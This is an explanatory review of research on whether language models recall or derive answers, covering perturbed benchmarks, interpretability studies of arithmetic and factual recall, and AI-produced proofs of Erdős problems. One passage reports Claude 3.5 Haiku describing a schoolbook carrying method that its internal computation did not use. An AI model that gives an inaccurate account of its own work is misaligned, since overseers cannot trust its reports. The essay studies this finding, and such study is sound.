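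In another experiment, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. The remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, though the early reasoning model o1-preview lost much less.

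The mistake looks like the result of a surface rule that a number after "but" should be subtracted. It could also come from assuming that every number in the problem is needed, which is reasonable because school problems seldom include extra ones. A child might make the same mistake for that reason, so a comparison with people would be especially useful.

These tests change a problem's content but keep the rules of arithmetic, whereas *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules. It describes a task as a function y = f_w(x), where x is the input, y is the correct output and w is the set of conditions people normally take for granted, such as counting in base 10. Most tests vary only x, but Wu and colleagues varied w in 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and a card game. For instance, 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9. Seven plus two makes nine, so the solver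 writes 0 and carries 1, and then one plus two plus six also makes nine. A model that recalls the familiar sum answers 89, which is not a valid number in base 9 because that base has no digit 9.

When the researchers asked GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, to think step by step, it got 98.2 per cent of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 38.6 per cent in base 9. It was right 90 per cent of the time when they asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, so it was not just ignoring the instruction. It added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Its scores followed how common each base is in text more closely than how different the base is from 10.

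| GPT-4's task | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98.2% in base 10 | 60.2% in base 8, 38.6% in base 9, 56.5% in base 11, 74.0% in base 16 |
| Predicting what a program does | 73.5% | 24.8% when lists count from 1 instead of 0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | 87.8% | 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped (guessing gives 50%) |
| Completing a set in a card game | 100% | 61% with one rule reversed |

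The changed versions may have been harder than the originals. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. They did not test people on the same tasks, and only suggest that people would manage them given enough time. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. They emphasise that a gap remained, but the improvement shows that much of the first failure was not due to a fixed inability. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Models that did well under the normal rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, which recall alone would not explain.

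All the models in that study date from early 2023, before developers trained reasoning models, so the scores may not reflect how current systems perform. Evidence on newer models comes from tests that disguise the material.

### Disguised languages and invented histories

In linguistics olympiads, contestants see a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new sentences. The puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, but some use fairly common languages, such as Italian, and a model that knows Italian can translate without working out the grammar. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that, to address this problem in the LingOly-TOO benchmark, experts devised ways to alter the language in each puzzle so that it looks new but the logic of the solution stays the same. Researchers can make many altered versions of one puzzle, so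 they can also check whether a model solves it consistently.

Khouja and colleagues, who created LingOly-TOO, found that models could sometimes answer the undisguised puzzles from what they already knew, and that the models' results varied widely between disguises of the same puzzle. Someone who has worked out the grammar should do equally well with any disguise. But a disguise also changes how the words are split into tokens for a language model, which may make the patterns harder to find.

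*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) takes the opposite approach to such puzzles, deleting some of the example sentences and recording which questions depend on them. If a model still answers a question correctly without a clue needed to solve it, the model must have used knowledge from elsewhere or guessed. This avoids the problem of added difficulty, because a correct answer is what counts against the model.

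In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of disguise to ordinary factual texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacements had to follow rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up. Events must also stay in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted much of the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking it and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

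The model is given the article and needs no outside knowledge, so if it reasons only from the text, it should do equally well on the real article and the invented ones. All nine models did worse on the invented ones when the questions required reasoning and the replacements changed the answer. Their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every drop was statistically significant. The table shows four of the models. The overall scores fell less because they also include questions whose answers stayed the same and questions that the article does not answer.

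| Model | Overall, real articles | Overall, invented articles | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers | Drop on lookup questions with changed answers | Failed reasoning questions where the model gave the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 3.1 points | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points | 5.0 points | 1.2% |
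| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points | 1.9 points | 3.2% |

The last column tests directly for recall, because a model that ignored the invented article and answered from memory would give the real-world answer. Each of the nine models gave that answer on only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the reasoning questions it failed. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models benefit from familiar material but seldom skip the reasoning and recite an answer.

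The test doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. A model might recall the answer when the article is real, but have nothing to recall when it is invented and make a mistake working the answer out. Its performance would then drop on invented articles, even though it never gave the real article's answer to a question about an invented one. The test rules out recall as the main cause of the errors on invented articles, but recall could still explain some of the successes on real ones.

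All nine models also did worse on lookup questions, where the text states the answer and the model only has to find it, so the drop is not specific to reasoning. Six of the models did significantly worse, and for GPT-OSS-120B the drops on lookup and reasoning questions were almost the same size. Familiar names may make a text easier for a model to follow, just as people read an article about the Apollo programme faster if they already know its history. When the correct answer was the same in both versions, however, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions.

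Longer reasoning did not remove the effect. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the OLMo-3 model, only one of which was trained to write out a chain of thought. The trained version scored 15.0 points higher on reasoning questions about real articles and 12.6 points higher on those about invented ones, so the gap between the two widened by 2.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, still made 1.78 times as many errors on the invented articles as on the real ones. But it answered more than 92 per cent of the questions about invented articles correctly, so most of its ability clearly carries over to unfamiliar material.

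### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A tester can also keep the concept the same and change the task. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then to use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem meant to follow that scheme with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

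The name comes from the story of Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only painted façades. It refers to a problem with using human exams to test models. An exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and the examiner can choose questions so that each misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer. If a model misunderstands the concept in a way no person would, it may still answer every question correctly.

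The seven models in the study defined concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. When they then had to say whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, about 55 per cent of the error rate for guessing, which is wrong half the time. These results fit recall well, because a definition is easy to memorise. But using a concept can also be harder than defining it. Many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one, and a model that works with tokens has no direct access to how words sound. The clearest evidence is therefore a model that contradicts itself, as GPT-4o did when it rejected its own rhyme.

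### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The most disputed of these experiments changed only the size of a problem. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs, and the solver has to move the stack to the third. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

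A simple method solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. The solver moves all but the largest disk to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. The smaller stacks are moved the same way, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Unlike someone who has only memorised solutions for small stacks, someone who understands the method can in principle apply it to a stack of any size.

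The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and had a program check every move. On easy puzzles, versions of the models without extra reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

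Shojaee and colleagues also put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt as a short program. The models then only had to follow instructions, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, because finding a method should take much more work than carrying it out. They concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps.

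A simpler explanation for why the program didn't help is that the models probably knew the method already, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. To address this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places, and again saw no improvement. This control is weaker than it appears because the checkers program leaves nearly all the searching to the model. It tells the model to try the possible moves and go back when it gets stuck, whereas the Tower of Hanoi program determines every move.

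*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, argued that the collapse came from the experiment's design. One of its objections is plainly correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original study marked models as wrong for not finding one. Apple's revised paper leaves out these cases, but Apple's researchers point out that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

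Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space, or stopped because they expected to. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for a solution with 12 disks but not with 13, and some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This objection matters for the largest stacks, and the revised paper no longer includes stacks of more than 12 disks. It does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the moves take up only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much space they have. But with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and running out of space would not explain an error that early.

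Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models had the method in some form, but not that they derived it, because a model could have memorised the program as easily as a student memorises the code for Dijkstra's algorithm. Asking for a program removes the long list of moves that made the original test hard, but it also makes recall possible again, which the growing stacks were meant to prevent.

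Small slips may explain much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model knows the method but gets one move in a hundred wrong, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73 per cent of the time (0.99³¹), eight disks 8 per cent of the time, and ten disks almost never. A steady error rate looks like a sudden loss of ability when one wrong move spoils the whole answer. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when they turned off the randomness in its choice of tokens, but a model can make slips without randomness.

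Slips can't explain all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with 12, although the method is the same. In the river crossing with three pairs, it went wrong at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, familiarity would be an important part of the explanation. But the puzzles also require different things. Someone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move, while the river crossing requires checking who is left with whom on both banks and in the boat. The comparison doesn't show whether familiarity or this difference explains the results. Both papers concern models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

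### Careless failures and practised successes

A person who understands long division still gets some divisions wrong. The same is true of models, so a single failure on a changed problem is weak evidence about what a model understands. Researchers can learn more from the kind of mistake. Slips should vary from one attempt to the next and become more common in longer problems. Recall should repeatedly produce the correct answer to the original problem, such as 89 for the sum in base 9. Asking the model to check its work also helps, since someone who understands a method can often find a slip by checking.

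Success on changed problems is harder to interpret than it used to be. A program that generates thousands of changed problems for a test can generate millions more for training, and a model trained on enough of them may pass by habit, as Nwadike and colleagues warn about school mathematics. Changing the rules doesn't prevent this, because people write about unusual rules too. Wu and colleagues say they can't know how often their changed conditions appear in the training data, so the true performance gap could be larger than they measured. Once a test is public, its changed problems can also become training data.

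People also come to understand arithmetic by practicing many variants, and a model that has seen enough examples may have learned the general principle behind them. A model that has learned only habits passes the test too, so a tester needs a change that the training did not cover to tell the two apart. This is difficult to guarantee when the developer does not publish the training data. Open mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody had a solution for the model to store.

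## Evidence from inside the model and its training data

An hour-long conversation could not reveal that Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies, but anyone who opened the machine would find the stored conversations. Opening a neural network is less helpful, because it contains only long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network calculates with those numbers. They then test their explanation by changing part of the network and checking whether its answers change as predicted.

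### A network that memorises first and calculates later

The clearest results come from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after ten is three o'clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn that 6 comes after 5 only from the table. In one run, on division with 97 numbers, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the examples it had not trained on. With a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised their training examples but did not generalise in the time allowed, even when they trained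 on 95 per cent of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums on the 113-hour clock. The network soon got all of these sums right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right.

The finished network places each number on a circle. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, so counting up 113 places leads back to the start. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network does this with the sines and cosines of the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

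cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. On a single circle, some wrong answers also give values close to 1, so the network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results. If the five results have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

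Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its error much larger, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent. When they blocked the signals that carry the five frequencies to the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

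They also removed the five frequencies at earlier stages of training and measured the error on the sums the network had trained on. If the network had memorised those sums, the removal should make little difference, and for the first 1,400 passes it did make little difference. Over the next 8,000 passes it did more and more damage, although the network still failed on new sums. Then the memorised solution faded and results on new sums suddenly improved. Without the ablation, the network had answered its training sums correctly throughout, first from memory and later by calculation.

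The middle stage affects how to interpret the tests with changed problems. After 9,000 passes, the general method was almost complete, but the memorised solution still interfered with it. A tester who gave the network new sums at that point would have seen it fail and might have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing general.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a training setting that pushes parameters towards zero. The memorised solution needs larger parameters than the general one, so weight decay favours the general one once it exists. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar constraint, though Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation. Memorising takes more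 capacity as the number of examples grows, while a general method takes the same capacity however many examples there are. A network that has generalised should therefore go back to memorising if it trains further on a small enough set of examples, and Varma and colleagues found that it did.

The long delay is not typical of all learning. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules and eliminated it in tasks like modular addition.

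The finished network clearly derives its answers, but it understands little in the sense used here. On the scale for Dijkstra's algorithm, it has a stored procedure. All its circles have 113 places, and nothing in it represents why the method works or how it would have to change for a clock with 112 hours.

### Adding 36 and 59 in a commercial model

A commercial language model has far more parameters and learns many tasks at once, so researchers have decoded only parts of one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they built a substitute for the neurons out of 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced how the features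 affected one another for a particular prompt, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit path relies on recall, since the model has memorised the sum of 6 and 9, as most people have. But the model uses this fact in many settings. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the reference looks like a sum, so the model is very unlikely to have learned this from the wording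 of addition problems.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do addition.

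Skemp's advice to talk with pupils about their thinking may not help with a language model. Here the model calculated its answer, but its explanation was closer to recall. However, it gave its one-word answer before anyone asked for an explanation. A model that writes down the carried digit before answering can use it in later steps, so the written method may then be part of the calculation.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found a similar patchwork in how several open language models do arithmetic. A small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and each neuron followed a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and favours the answer 5. No single rule is enough, but together they can pick out the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues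 call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor simply memorise.

How close this comes to derivation depends on the rules. The rule about last digits is true of all whole numbers, and combined with a good enough estimate of the size, it leaves only one possible answer. A model that combines the two reaches the answer from facts that make it correct. A neuron for results between 4 and 6 is more like a table entry that covers a few cases instead of one. A bag of heuristics therefore belongs somewhere between a filled-in template and a stored procedure. It works only on the cases its rules cover, and nothing in it marks which cases those are, whereas the addition method taught in school works for numbers of any length.

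### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. If it had only memorised the sentence, it would not have needed to represent Texas.

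The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they weakened the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they weakened the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain the change. Researchers have used similar interventions to test whether game-playing models keep track of the board.

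The model still had to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital, and it derived the answer by combining the two facts. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin, which was active at the same time as the two-step route. The model therefore both recalled the answer and worked it out.

These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. They trace the steps in the substitute features, which imitate the original model imperfectly, so most of the evidence comes from the swap and the other interventions on the original model. The Dallas example shows that the model can derive an answer within a single pass, without writing anything down, but not how often it does.

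### Tracing answers to training documents

Other researchers look for the source of an answer in the training data. Counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without an example, requires training many models. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how much a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to 2.5 billion tokens of their training data. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. Each factual question depended on a largely different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents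 usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, and they often showed how to solve them with a formula or code.

Ruis and colleagues found that training documents helped a model with many problems of the same kind. Suppose a problem asks for the slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11), which is (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 2. A document that explains the formula helps with any pair of points, while a document that contains only this problem and its answer helps with this problem alone.

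Part of the contrast could come from the sample, since the 2.5 billion tokens were only a fraction of the training data. Any large sample is likely to include some of the many documents that contain a well-known fact, but it could easily miss a page with one particular slope problem. The sampling doesn't explain why the same documents influenced many different problems, which is the stronger evidence that the models had learned a procedure, though not that they had learned why it works.

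### Removing memorised text

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a model, removing the parts used for one should leave the other intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data.

The method relies on how a model's error changes when its parameters shift slightly in some direction. If many texts depend on that direction, the error rises for all of them, so the average error across texts curves steeply upwards. If only one memorised passage depends on it, the error for that passage may rise sharply, but the average hardly changes. Directions in which the average is nearly flat are therefore a good place to look for memorised text.

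The researchers split each matrix of parameters into simple components and gave each component a curvature score, λμ, where μ measures how strongly the model's activity runs along the component's input side and λ measures how strongly the error responds on its output side. In three of the model's layers, they kept the highest-scoring components, which together made up 60 per cent of the total score, and deleted the rest. Before the deletion, the model reproduced 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards, it reproduced 3.4 per cent of them and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations.

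| Task | Score after the deletion, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same steps before and after the deletion and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but its total changed from the correct 260 to 220. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

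Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised many of the sums, or it may calculate them with rules that each cover a few cases, as Nikankin and colleagues found. Or the deleted components may have included a precise method that only arithmetic uses. Merullo and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who argue that language models add with trigonometry, much as the small network does on its clock. A component that only arithmetic uses would look nearly flat on average, even if it were part of an elegant algorithm. The method therefore separates widely shared components from specialised ones, and not all specialised components hold memorised text.

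General damage may also explain some of the drop, since the deletion made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single wrong token makes a sum or a quotation wrong, so a slightly impaired model could fail at these first. The unchanged logic scores are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only recites, because its ability to recite had almost disappeared. Researchers have also disabled model components to study theory of mind.

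Curvature is also less informative about single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined image generators with a related measure that changes the input instead of the parameters. The measure could indicate when a model had begun to memorise, but not how often the model copied a particular image.

### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a bolder claim. They argue that one direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it reasons or recalls. They studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activity just before the answer and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory from the average for questions that call for reasoning:

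r = average activity (reasoning questions) − average activity (memory questions)

"What is the capital city of the USA?" is a memory question, and "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" is a reasoning question. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large set of exam questions needed. The ratings agreed closely with how far the model's activity on each question lay along r (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama 3 and 0.75 in Mistral).

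Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of r to their activity on reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of r on memory questions. Scores mostly rose, but by very different amounts. On exam questions that need reasoning, Gemma 2 improved from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent and Mistral only from 20.8 to 21.7 per cent. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points. Suppressing r lowered scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself, as one would expect if the models partly remembered the original problems.

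Some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers collected 184 questions that a model had answered wrongly while its activity lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Pushing the activity to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. But accuracy started at 0, so any change to the model could only have raised it.

A more basic difficulty is that r distinguishes two kinds of question, which doesn't show that it distinguishes two ways of answering them. A model that has memorised a famous mathematical problem and its solution may still represent it as a mathematical problem. The two kinds also differ in topic and vocabulary, which r could reflect. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the questions across subjects, formats and languages.

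In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Nabi, an independent researcher, recorded the activity of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction in that activity separated the two groups with 99.75 per cent accuracy. A simple program that used only which words occurred in each question reached 96 per cent. Almost all of the separation could therefore come from the wording, though the experiment does not prove that it does.

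Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. A single direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but its similarity to the original direction averaged only about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Nabi did not steer either version, so the study cannot show whether the direction affects how the model answers. Researchers cannot assume that a direction found in an ordinary language model will detect recall in a reasoning model, because the extra training may have changed it.

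OLMo 2, one of the models that Hong and colleagues studied, would allow a better test because its training data are public. Researchers could compare mathematical problems that appear in the data with equally hard ones that do not. If the direction tracks recall, it should separate these two groups, even though both are mathematics.

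## What solutions to unsolved problems show

Even without access to a model's training data, researchers can rule out a recalled solution if the model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. This argument has three premises:

1. Nobody had written down a solution before the model's training data ended.
2. The model's solution is correct.
3. The main idea came from the model and not from its users.

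If all three are true, the model did not recall the solution and must have worked out at least part of it. The solution has to be a full proof, because a model that only says whether a conjecture is true can be right half the time by guessing. The proof also has to be correct, since any model can write a new false proof.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks which ones are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved problems and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős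 Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he was not aware of a solution.

GPT-5's search was useful, since Bloom did not know of these papers. But GPT-5 had looked the solutions up, rather than recalling them from training or deriving them. The mistake was to treat a label on a website as proof that no solution existed. This is especially risky for obscure problems, where an old paper is easily overlooked. If hundreds of specialists have worked on a problem for decades, they are much less likely to have all missed a published solution.

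Later results are more convincing for this reason. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mentat's *The redemption proof* notes that Bloom, who had corrected Weil's claim, co-wrote a paper verifying the disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were forgotten ones that needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They count the unit distance problem among three exceptions, all famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

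Mathematicians also look for the sources of a proof's individual steps. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by Astra, its next major model. One settled whether every group, a basic structure in algebra, can be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. Scientific American reported that experts found the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, summarised the argument on a mathematics forum and called it creative and elementary. Such a search can reveal an earlier source but cannot prove that none exists.

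Researchers can also test models on problems whose solutions are unpublished. The First Proof project collected problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had never posted online. The organisers therefore knew that every problem was solvable, and a model could not have memorised the contributors' proofs. In the project's second round, four AI systems attempted ten such problems. For seven of them, expert referees passed at least one solution.

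### FrontierMath Erdős

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones the models fail to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced a benchmark in September 2026 to measure both. Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting conjectures that were open in August and chose 68 for the benchmark. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

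Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human guidance or internet connection, but it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices. At Astra's actual prices, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices, which excluded one that cost $405.

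Epoch AI gave Astra additional attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The table combines the official and additional attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
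| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The other models' scores of zero do not show that they can only recall. They had one attempt each at very hard problems, and Astra needed several attempts at some of the problems it solved. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the disproof relied on.

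Astra's proofs for Problem 126 are further evidence against recall. The problem concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. In other attempts it proved weaker bounds, n^(1/3) and n^(1/8), by what appear to be different arguments. A model recalling a stored proof would be more likely to produce the same one each time. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that they examined the proofs only superficially, and that whether two proofs are really different is partly subjective.

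Bloom's judgement that the 68 problems were open could still be wrong, as it was for the ten that GPT-5 looked up, though most of the 68 have received much attention for decades. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The training data of every model that Epoch AI had tested by then ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems. Later models may learn the published solutions, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training cut-off.

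### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of those 17 solutions came from the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9 per cent of the problems attempted.

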